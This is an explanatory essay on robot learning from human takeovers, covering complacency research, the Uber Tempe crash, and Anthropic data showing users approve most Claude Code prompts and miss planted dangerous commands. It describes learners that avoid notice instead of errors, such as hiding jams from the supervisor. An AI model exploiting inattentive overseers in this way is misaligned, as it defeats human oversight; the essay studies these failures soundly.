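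For some purposes, all takeovers can be treated as expressing the same judgement. In the off-switch game, the robot only has to decide whether to go ahead, so a car should let a person take over even if they just want to drive for fun.

A learning algorithm meant to improve the car's driving needs information about why people take over. Suppose each driver takes over when the benefit, whatever its source, exceeds the effort of taking over, which is set at 1. The task gap in the table is how much better the person would drive than the car.

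| Situation | Task gap | Other benefit | Total | Takes over? | RLIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car is about to run a red light | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes | −1 |
| The car creeps through a junction with a driver waiting behind | 0.2 | 2 (less embarrassment) | 2.2 | Yes | −1 |
| The car creeps through the same junction with nobody behind | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | No | 0 |
| The car drives well on a mountain road | −0.5 | 3 (enjoyment) | 2.5 | Yes | −1 |

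The three takeovers receive the same penalty, although their task gaps are 5, 0.2 and −0.5. The negative gap is from the mountain road, where the car was driving better than the person would have.

The defender's reply works quite well at the junction. The car can probably see the driver behind, and it can avoid the takeover by creeping less when someone is waiting. That is a good lesson about driving among other people, even though the person took over out of embarrassment. Takeovers prompted by frustration or passengers' discomfort are often similar, because the car's behaviour causes those feelings.

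If a driver takes over on a mountain road because they want to drive, no way of driving by the car would have satisfied them. Training the car to avoid such takeovers can only teach it something false about its driving or, if it also chooses the route, teach it to avoid mountains. The same is true when the driver takes over to fetch a sandwich. Calling enjoyment a kind of value doesn't settle whether a better action by the automation would have prevented the takeover, which is what matters here.

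The defender could instead treat these takeovers as noise, which both formulas allow for. But noise averages out over many trips only if it is unrelated to where the car is and what it is doing, and people drive for fun on particular roads. If drivers take over in 2% of city minutes because the car errs, and in 10% of mountain minutes because they enjoy the bends, more data will only increase the learner's confidence that its mountain driving is five times worse than its city driving.

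Counting every motive as part of value also creates a more basic problem. If the model can add any extra benefit at each moment, it can make the threshold rule fit any record of takeovers perfectly, by adding a large benefit just before each takeover and subtracting a large one everywhere else. The rule is then true by definition. It fits equally well whether the car runs every red light or none, so the learner can no longer infer anything from the record about how well the car drives.

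A more careful defender would tie the extra benefits only to things the system can record, such as a passenger in the car, a driver close behind, the length of the trip, the software release and the user's experience. The model would estimate one benefit for each and apply it to every trip. This version makes predictions that can fail. If embarrassment explains the takeovers at junctions, they should become rarer after an update stops the car from creeping. If enjoyment explains the takeovers on mountain roads, they should stay about as common across releases.

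It would also help to ask drivers right after a takeover why they did it, instead of in an interview months later. Their answers may be wrong, and neither drivers nor researchers can easily check them. But even a rough division into "the car was doing something wrong" and "I wanted to drive" would separate the first row of the table from the last.

Separating takeovers caused by errors from those caused by preference becomes more important as the automation improves. Suppose drivers take over 20 times per 1,000 miles because of errors and twice because they feel like driving. Errors then account for 91% of takeovers. If takeovers due to errors fall to two per 1,000 miles and the others stay the same, errors account for only half.

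## Whether letting automation run means approval

In a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, eight people supervised a simulated robot arm and left it alone for about 160,000 of its 200,000 steps. EIL, RLIF and Sirius, in different ways, count such steps in the robot's favour. That is reasonable if the person was watching and had no objection, but not if they were distracted.

### The case for counting it

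The assumption that letting automation run means approval is plausible in the laboratory. Someone supervising a peg insertion watches one thing for about five seconds with a mouse within reach, so if they don't intervene, they probably saw nothing they objected to. The one-tenth-scale car also drove more smoothly when its training included the steps where the expert didn't intervene.

Another argument relies on very few assumptions about psychology. If people are more likely to take over from a bad action than from a good one, then learning that they left an action alone makes it more likely that the action was good. How much more likely depends on how often they notice bad actions.

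Suppose a robot takes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are bad. The person takes over during 90% of the bad actions they notice and 2% of the good ones.

| Bad actions noticed | Takeovers from bad actions | Bad actions left alone | Chance that an action left alone was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 80% | 72 | 28 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 45 | 55 | 5.9% |
| 20% | 18 | 82 | 8.5% |

If the person always notices, leaving an action alone lowers the chance that it was bad from 10% to 1.1%. If they notice half the time, it lowers the chance only to 5.9%, and a learner that copied every action left alone would copy 55 bad ones instead of 10. (Someone who isn't watching would also make fewer needless takeovers, but allowing for that changes 5.9% only to 5.8%.)

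More data helps if lapses of attention are brief. Suppose the arm makes the same kind of move ten times and the person lets it run each time. If they notice half of the moves, at random, the chance that this kind of move is bad falls from 10% to about 0.03%. If they either watch all ten or answer email throughout, it falls only to about 6%, hardly lower than after one move.

### Gauges that people stopped watching

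*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on how often people notice automation failures. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment, with 24 adults.

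Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually the routine caught this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the participant didn't do so within ten seconds, the fault cleared anyway. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also that the routine was not completely reliable and they had to catch whatever it missed.

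For half of the participants, the routine caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups began about equally well, but from the second block onwards the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer of the routine's misses. The variable group's detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers turned the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but didn't catch up.

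Both groups had done similarly well when they watched the gauges without automation, so the constant group could evidently do the task. There was no clear difference between people whose routine missed two faults per block and those whose routine missed seven. This seems to conflict with signal detection theory, which predicts that more frequent failures should make people readier to act, but with about six people at each level, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

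In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they very efficiently caught the faults the routine missed, whether or not its reliability varied. So in one simulator, when people had nothing else to do, leaving the routine alone was good evidence that the gauges were fine. It was much poorer evidence when they were also steering. A learning algorithm that receives only the robot's camera images can't distinguish these situations.

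In another experiment in the 1992 report, software ran one of the three tasks and occasionally made small errors. Participants reported 50% of the deviations when the software ran the tracking task, 40% when it ran the gauge task, and 25% when it ran the fuel task. They reported only after finishing a block, so they may have noticed some deviations and forgotten them. Still, it is not unduly pessimistic to assume that a supervisor notices half of the bad actions.

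### The argument about complacency

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They connected it with automation bias, the tendency to follow a decision aid instead of checking. This bias produces errors of omission, when people fail to act because the aid didn't prompt them, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice. A robot supervisor's failure to notice a jam resembles the first kind of error, and a programmer's approval of a harmful command resembles the second.

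Researchers disagree about the word "complacency." In the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues called it poorly defined and quoted the definition NASA used for coding aircraft incidents, which includes "self-satisfaction" and an unjustified assumption that all is well. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove any such attitude, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will miss some failures. In their view, researchers should call people complacent only for checking less often than they should.

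The objection applies well to the gauges. A missed fault cleared after ten seconds, so to catch every one, a participant had to look at least once every ten seconds, or about 60 times per block, to find two faults. Someone told to concentrate on flying might reasonably have chosen not to. But by the same reasoning, people should have looked more when the routine missed seven faults, and there was no sign of this in the experiment.

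The dispute over whether the supervisor was careless or had better things to look at matters less for a learning algorithm than for assigning blame, because in either case the supervisor didn't judge the action.

People may also be slower to suspect automation that has worked well. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026), people used aids whose reliability dropped without warning. Those whose aid had started out 90% reliable needed a larger drop than the comparison group before they reported a failure. If robot supervisors behave similarly, they will still appear to approve of a policy for a while when it gets worse after a good week.

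### Nineteen minutes in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was a modified Volvo. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic braking while its own system was driving and relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in.

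She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but changed its classification of her several times and, Fortune (2019) reported, never predicted that she would cross the car's path. According to Smart Cities Dive, it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Video from inside the car showed the operator looking down for an extended period towards where she had put her phone, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. She took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before impact.

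Suppose a learner had trained on this drive at ten steps a second. RLIF would have penalized the step just before she touched the wheel. EIL would have labeled the last 1.5 seconds before the takeover bad and everything earlier good enough. But Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. So for at least a second and a half, EIL would have recorded an operator who wasn't looking at the road as approving driving that the later software would have corrected.

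If Herzberg had crossed a little later, the operator would probably not have touched the wheel, and the record would have shown no takeover, as it would for an attentive operator on a quiet road.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against automation complacency in its operators as a contributing factor. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one five months before the crash. Investigators study such drives because they ended badly, so the crash doesn't show how often test operators look away. It does show why a camera pointed at the operator can be more informative than the takeover record.

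### Approving an agent's commands

A programmer who accepts each of an AI agent's commands seems to give better evidence of approval than a driver who does nothing, because accepting takes a deliberate click. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure had risen to 97%, which led Anthropic to change the default.

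A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention. If 3% of commands are objectionable, a user who reads every prompt and rejects exactly those commands will approve 97%, and so will a user who reads none of the prompts and rejects 3% at random. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the rate suggests that many users click reflexively.

It also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So users are willing to refuse. But a plan contains far more to disagree with than a command to run some tests, and rejecting it is a natural way to ask for a different one. A better comparison would hold the quality of the proposal fixed and vary only the type of dialogue.

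The prompts users see are also a selected sample. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. If people do this mostly for harmless commands, the remaining prompts are riskier than average, and a 97% approval rate is more worrying. If the least careful people do it, the remaining prompts go mostly to more careful users.

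Anthropic's planted-error test is much stronger evidence. An outside firm gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

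These figures can be used to estimate how strongly approval indicates that a command is safe. Testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If people approve 97% of safe ones, they are only 1.12 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user's approval lowers the chance of danger only to about one in 1,120. After 50 prompts, the ratio is about 1.02, so approval is almost no evidence of safety.

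The 97% comes from real users, while the 86.4% comes from testers, who were probably less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also building a case for replacing manual approval with its classifier. The decline within sessions may partly reflect that people who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. But these biases would have to be very large to turn 13.6% into a rate that justified treating approvals as judgements.

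### When an agent should ask

If people stop reading prompts because there are too many, designers could ask less often and at better moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate where to place checks in a task with many steps.

Researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel. Participants usually checked whether the final result looked right, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time.

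The model turns this routine into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Then

T(i, j) = confirm + P(steps i + 1 to j are all right) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T*(m − 1)]

T*(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step j, when the later checks are in the best places. The sum runs over every step m where the first error might be. The user diagnoses the error by inspecting steps i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes steps m to j. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the best next check from each starting point.

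In a shopping task with eight steps, each step has an 87.5% chance of being right and takes 20 seconds to redo. All eight are right 34% of the time. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes seven steps in 140 seconds. With a check after step 4, it redoes three steps in 60 seconds. If the error is at step 8, the extra check saves nothing. But the first error falls in the first four steps 41% of the time and in the last four only 24% of the time, so checking early is usually worthwhile.

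Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules on 48 people with a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task with scheduled checks and with a single check at the end, on similar content with the error in the same place. Scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Tasks took about 29% less time when the error came early, 2% less when it came in the middle and 4.5% more when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that these checks disrupted the task.

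This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks are better than one at the end. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test with people whether a few checks are also better than a check after every step, which is the arrangement most likely to make people click through without thinking.

More importantly, the model assumes that a user who checks a step always judges it correctly. The experiment made this more likely, because sessions lasted about 15 minutes and six of the seven trials contained an error, which gave participants good reason to look. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command among dozens of prompts. If checks catch only a fraction of errors but still take the user's time, the model will put them in the wrong places unless it includes that fraction.

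Even in the first study, where the researchers asked people to look for errors, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In two, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it was unclear whether that was wrong. In the other three, participants noticed something was off but overlooked where it had started because they expected the agent to correct itself. At least at first, they were waiting for that correction rather than approving of the agent's actions or failing to pay attention.

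### Telling approval from inattention

Researchers can separate these cases only if they record more than the takeovers. The table shows the results that three measurements would probably give for a flawed action that the person left alone.

| Why the person let it run | Gaze | Answer if asked about the action | Response to a serious planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged it good enough | On the robot | "It's fine" | Takes over |
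| Saw a flaw but thought a takeover wasn't worth the effort | On the robot | Describes the flaw | Takes over |
| Waited to see if the robot would recover | On the robot | Describes the flaw | Takes over late |
| Wasn't watching | Elsewhere | Doesn't know | Misses it |

Gaze is the easiest to record, and even a crude record helps. In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the person watches half of them and an eye tracker shows which. The person watched and left alone about 450 actions, and 1.1% of those were bad. Of the 500 unwatched actions, 10% were bad, which is the robot's overall rate. A learner could then count the watched actions that were left alone as approved and ignore the unwatched ones, instead of treating every action left alone as 5.9% likely to be bad.

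People can look in the right direction and still not notice a problem, though. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman repeated the gauge experiment in 1997 with the gauges in the centre of the screen instead of at the edge, and people whose automation had constant reliability still monitored it poorly.

Probes measure the operator's judgement more directly. The experimenter pauses the run at a random moment and asks whether the last action was acceptable. But people who expect questions watch more carefully. In the 1992 experiment with the small errors, Parasuraman and colleagues didn't ask about the errors after every block, so that participants wouldn't start searching for them. As a result, participants had to remember what they had seen.

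Researchers can directly measure how often a person responds to a bad action by planting errors. This is easy when the error is only text in a prompt, as in Anthropic's test, and harder with a real car. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because someone who catches a robot dropping a glass may still miss a slow drift.

Measuring one supervisor's detection rate precisely also takes many planted errors. If a supervisor catches 9 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. With the numbers above, the chance that an action left alone was bad would then be between 3.7% and 7.7%. Planting more errors narrows the range, but it also makes failures more common and gives the supervisor a reason to become more alert. Pooling results from many supervisors avoids this, but the average may not describe either the people who watch or the people who don't.

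## What a wrong model of the overseer costs a learner

A learning method can assume something false about its supervisor and still produce a good robot. RLIF's penalties, for example, work as long as takeovers tend to come when things are going badly. If the value-threshold assumption is wrong, the harm depends on what relies on it, which can be the proof that a method works, the simulated overseers used to test it, or the training itself.

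### What RLIF's guarantee rests on

Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how far the policy that RLIF learns can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V_learned ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_person) + δε/(1 − γ)

Each V is the total discounted reward that a policy collects from the start of the task. V* belongs to the best policy, V_person to the person's own policy, and V_ref to the reference policy by which they judge the robot. The min selects whichever of V_person and V_ref is closer to V*. The rest of the formula is the loss that the person's tolerance allows. Someone who accepts any action worth up to δ less than the one they want may let the robot lose δ at every step, which adds up to δ/(1 − γ). The factor ε is the share of steps on which the learned policy departs from the person's policy or the reference policy, whichever share is larger. A robot with continuous movements almost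 never matches either policy exactly, so ε is close to 1.

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, γ is 0.99, and the best policy has a value of 100. The reference policy has a value of 95, the person's policy has a value of 90, and δ is 0.1. The learned policy then falls short of the best policy by at most 5 + 10 = 15. For DAgger, which copies the person, the same proof gives a bound of 10 + 10 = 20.

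The tolerance term depends entirely on the value-threshold assumption. In the proof, the probability that the operator doesn't take over at a given step is β if the gap is within δ and 1 − β if it is larger. As long as β is above 0.5, the policy that causes the fewest takeovers keeps the gap within δ in every state. If people instead respond to several seconds of poor progress, whether they take over at a step also depends on the steps before it, so the proof doesn't apply.

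The min term depends on the person judging by a higher standard than they can meet. The overseer in the proof goes beyond equation 5.1 by also comparing the robot's action with what the reference policy would have done. Under equation 5.1 alone, a robot that copied the person's clumsy moves would never exceed the threshold, so it would have no reason to improve on them.

The proof also assumes that the person would never take over from their own policy. Under the proof's rule, the person's actions must then stay within δ of the reference policy's, so with the numbers above the person can be worth at most 10 less than the reference. A clumsy supervisor worth 60 meets this condition only if δ is at least 0.35. At 0.35, the limit on the robot's shortfall is 5 + 35 = 40, which equals the supervisor's own shortfall. The theorem therefore never guarantees a robot better than its supervisor when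 ε is close to 1. The evidence that RLIF can produce one comes from experiments.

### Slower learning and the wrong goal

β doesn't appear in the limit at all, so random mistakes by the supervisor don't change what RLIF eventually learns, though they do change how long it takes. With β at 0.6 instead of 0.95, the learner needs about 100 times as many observations to tell a bad action from a good one with the same confidence.

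Mistakes that favour one kind of action are worse. Suppose a robot arm can approach a hole from the front or from behind. From the front, it jams on 5% of attempts, and the person notices 90% of the jams. From behind, it jams on 10% of attempts, but the person notices only 20% of the jams because the arm's wrist hides the peg.

| Approach | Attempts that jam | Jams noticed | Attempts with a takeover |
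|---|---|---|---|
| From the front | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| From behind | 10% | 20% | 2% |

RLIF would learn to approach from behind, which halves the takeovers but doubles the jams. More data would only reinforce this behavior, because RLIF's rewards penalize takeovers, and here avoiding takeovers differs from avoiding mistakes.

So a wrong model of takeovers does little lasting harm if worse actions still lead to more takeovers. This apparently held well enough on the real arm, since the policy that avoided takeovers also inserted the peg and unfolded the cloth. But attempts were short, one person was watching closely, and jams were presumably hard to miss.

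### Overseers who follow the rule

In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested RLIF mainly with simulated overseers, on tasks that included turning a pen with a 24-joint robotic hand and making a two-legged figure walk. Some overseers took over according to the value gap and others at random moments. On the pen task, the average success rate was 77.8% with value-based takeovers and 35.1% with random ones.

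How well the overseer could do the task had a large effect, which the averages don't show. The table gives success rates for the pen task and percentages of a reference score for the walking task.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF, takeovers by value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
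| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

Random takeovers carry no information about which actions are bad, but the walker trained with them still reached 107 when the overseer was skilled. This is probably because the robot's own steps drew penalties, while the starting demonstrations and the overseer's steps got 0. A learner that avoids penalties will then imitate the overseer, which works if the overseer is good. The timing of takeovers mattered when the overseer walked badly. An RLIF robot's success with a skilled overseer is therefore weak evidence that the overseer's timing was informative.

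The overseer with a score of 20 was also odd, because it walked terribly but judged walking by the values of an excellent walker. Luo and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the overseers worse judgement. For the overseer with a score of 20, the robot's score fell from 103 to 67 when the reference values came from a mediocre walker, and to 34 when they came from a very poor one. For the best overseer, it fell from 109 to 86 and then to 79, though the last figure varied enormously between runs. All of these overseers still compared action values with a threshold, so the test can't show what happens when people use a different rule.

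Luo and colleagues say they ran the real-robot experiment to confirm that their model reflects real human takeovers, but the experiment's success is weak evidence of why the operator took over.

*MILE* has a similar weakness. Korkmaz and Bıyık trained it on four simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft and opening a drawer. After one round of 15 attempts, it did best or tied for best on every task, tying with RLIF on peg insertion and with three imitation methods on the landing. In a longer test on two of the tasks, it matched the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds of one attempt each and then passed it. A plain neural network trained to predict takeovers did worse, which suggests that the structure of the MILE formula helps. But the simulated people took over according to that formula, and their expectations came from 100 recorded attempts by the robot they were watching,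 so MILE had a correct model of its overseers that its competitors lacked.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also trained MILE with a real person supervising the arm and the octagonal block. With three attempts per round, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds, while the imitation methods barely improved. This is better evidence that modelling what people expect is useful. But the methods differed in more than how they modelled the timing of interventions, and the comparison left out RLIF, so it doesn't isolate the cause.

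### Six methods under four kinds of supervisor

RLIF and MILE each did well under overseers that their own designers had programmed, so the choice of simulated overseer matters when researchers compare methods. To test this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people oversee six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 training runs in all. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated overseers. One took over when progress was poor, one when the current action was poor, and one at random, as often as real people did.

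All three simulated supervisors corrected the robot with the same policy, which succeeds about 50–70% of the time. They differed only in when they took over, so the comparison isolates the effect of timing unusually well.

Under the progress-based supervisor, the six methods ranked in the same order by final success as they did with real people, a rank correlation of 1. The other two supervisors gave different orders. The one that judged actions made HG-DAgger look better than it should have, and random takeovers did the same for human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, which keeps the corrections as ordinary training data. A laboratory that relied on either of these supervisors could have spent months improving the wrong method.

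Only one of the 720 possible orders of six methods is a perfect match, but swapping two neighbours in the ranking would still have given a correlation of 0.94, and some neighbours were probably close. RLIF and human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning both failed to learn within the training budget, so their order at the bottom may be luck. Three of the other four methods are Q-OIL and two versions of it, one without its imitation term and one without its bonus. The progress rule also had an advantage, because Teegavarapu and colleagues had tuned it to human takeovers on the same family of tasks. The result is promising, but it comes from four people and two tasks, and another laboratory should repeat it.

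It is also the closest thing to a test of RLIF's penalty with several real supervisors, and RLIF did badly. The budget of 8,000 or 12,000 steps was small but not unreasonable, since Luo's peg robot learned in 20 minutes, or at most 12,000 steps. RLIF's poor result doesn't show that the value-threshold assumption was to blame, because the reinforcement learning method that assumes very little about timing also failed.

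### Assuming less about the timing

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Luo, Xu and colleagues, presents a method called HIL-SERL. A person can take over from the robot at any time, but the takeover itself earns no reward or penalty. The robot is rewarded for completing the task, which a trained classifier can judge from camera images.

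According to *UniIntervene++*, HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's recent experience. Training draws on both stores, so the learner trains on corrections more often than if they were stored only once. It doesn't have to treat them as correct, because the task reward reflects their results.

This method would be safer for the arm that can hide its jams, because an approach that jams on 10% of attempts earns less reward than one that jams on 5%, whether or not anybody noticed. A needless takeover wastes some of the person's time and adds a few unnecessary steps to the data, but it doesn't teach the robot that its last move was bad. The method requires the designer to supply a reliable signal of success.

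Tech Briefs reports that HIL-SERL robots assembled a computer motherboard perfectly after one to two hours of training. They also succeeded every time at knocking one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. These robots learned from real people, so a method can do very well without a theory of why people take over.

A learner with a wrong model of its overseer may learn more slowly. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* reports that its method, which decides state by state how far to follow the person, reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. The timing of takeovers also affects what ends up in the data. *TimelyDAgger* points out that a takeover can be accurate and take little effort but still come at a moment that is of little use for training.

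### Two critics

Q-OIL adds a bonus to the task reward for steps where the person is steering. The bonus encourages the robot to explore the places the person took it to, but it must not spread back to whatever made the person take over.

Reinforcement learning algorithms often use a critic, a neural network that estimates action values. It learns partly from its own estimate of the next state, so a reward at one step gradually raises the value of the steps before it. Q-OIL uses two critics to control this:

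1. The robot acts, and the person takes over when they like. Every step goes into the data with its task reward, and with a bonus b if the person was steering.
2. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. Its target for a step is r + γ × Q_task(next step).
3. The optimistic critic also gets the bonus, but it takes the value of the next step from the task critic. Its target is r + b + γ × Q_task(next step).
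4. The policy learns to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, with a mild pull towards copying the person's corrections.

Suppose a robot arm can either keep making progress on its own, which is worth 0.8, or get stuck and be rescued, which is worth 0.6 in task reward. If the bonus b is 0.025 for each step the person steers, as in the published simulations, a 20-step rescue collects bonuses worth 0.46 after discounting. A single critic would pass 0.45 of that back to the move that got the arm stuck, raising that move's value to 1.05, so the arm would learn to get stuck. With two critics, the move's value stays at 0.6 and only the steps the person steered get the bonus.

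Teegavarapu and colleagues showed this failure on a 20-by-20 grid. A single critic spread the bonus over every square the learner had visited, and the learner never found the goal. On robot tasks with simulated supervisors, Q-OIL worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but the version with one critic broke down as the bonus grew.

This is the clearest case of a learner picking up the wrong goal from takeovers, but no real person was involved. In the failures recorded with real supervisors, the learner either didn't learn within the budget or needed a great deal of human effort to learn. It would be easy to run the single-critic version with a few people.

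Q-OIL itself outperformed the other methods with the four human participants in simulation. On a real arm, with one person supervising three tasks, it succeeded 10 to 50% more often than the alternatives and needed almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained model that controls two arms. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for the version without the bonus. On a second task, pouring coffee beans, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts compared with 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance.

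The bonus should fade as the robot improves, because takeovers become a smaller share of the data. It may not fade much in a short run, since people were still steering for 18% of the training steps on the bag task. As Teegavarapu and colleagues acknowledge, some of the bonus can also reach moves that nobody steered, because neural networks give similar actions similar values.

Their simulations also show when false assumptions about corrections do little harm. When a perfect expert gave the corrections, most methods learned quickly and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead grew as the corrections got worse. RLIF's walker results showed much the same pattern for intervention timing, which hardly mattered when the overseer was skilled.

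### A program that takes over first

*UniIntervene* avoids most of the problem by leaving fewer takeovers to people. Its program measures how far the robot has recently fallen behind the progress it should be making:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ ρⁱ × (m − ΔVᵢ)

V is the current estimated value, on a scale from 0 to 1, ΔVᵢ is how much it rose i steps ago, and m is the expected rise per step. The factor ρ makes older steps count for less. Suppose V is 0.3, m is 0.02 and the window is ten steps, ignoring ρ. A complete stall gives a risk of 0.7 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.14. A single drop of 0.05 during otherwise normal progress gives 0.7 × 0.07, or about 0.05. The program therefore reacts more to a persistent stall than to a single drop, rather like Gai's observer, though the program's window has a fixed length.

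On five real tasks, people steered the robot for 34.3% of the training steps with HIL-SERL alone and 14.6% with the program added. The share fell by about half or more on every task, so the reduction in human work is convincing. The increase in success rate from 81% to 88% is much less certain because each figure comes from only 100 attempts.

The program needs an accurate estimate of progress, though it doesn't need a model of when people take over. Its designers trained that estimate partly on labels that rise steadily from 0 to 1 over each successful attempt and stay at 0 for each failed one. The labels therefore rise even while the arm is dropping a part, if the attempt later succeeds, and they show no progress in the first half of a failed attempt, even if that half went well. If the program learns these mistakes, it will step in too early or too late, and the robot will learn from recoveries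 it didn't need or miss the ones it did.
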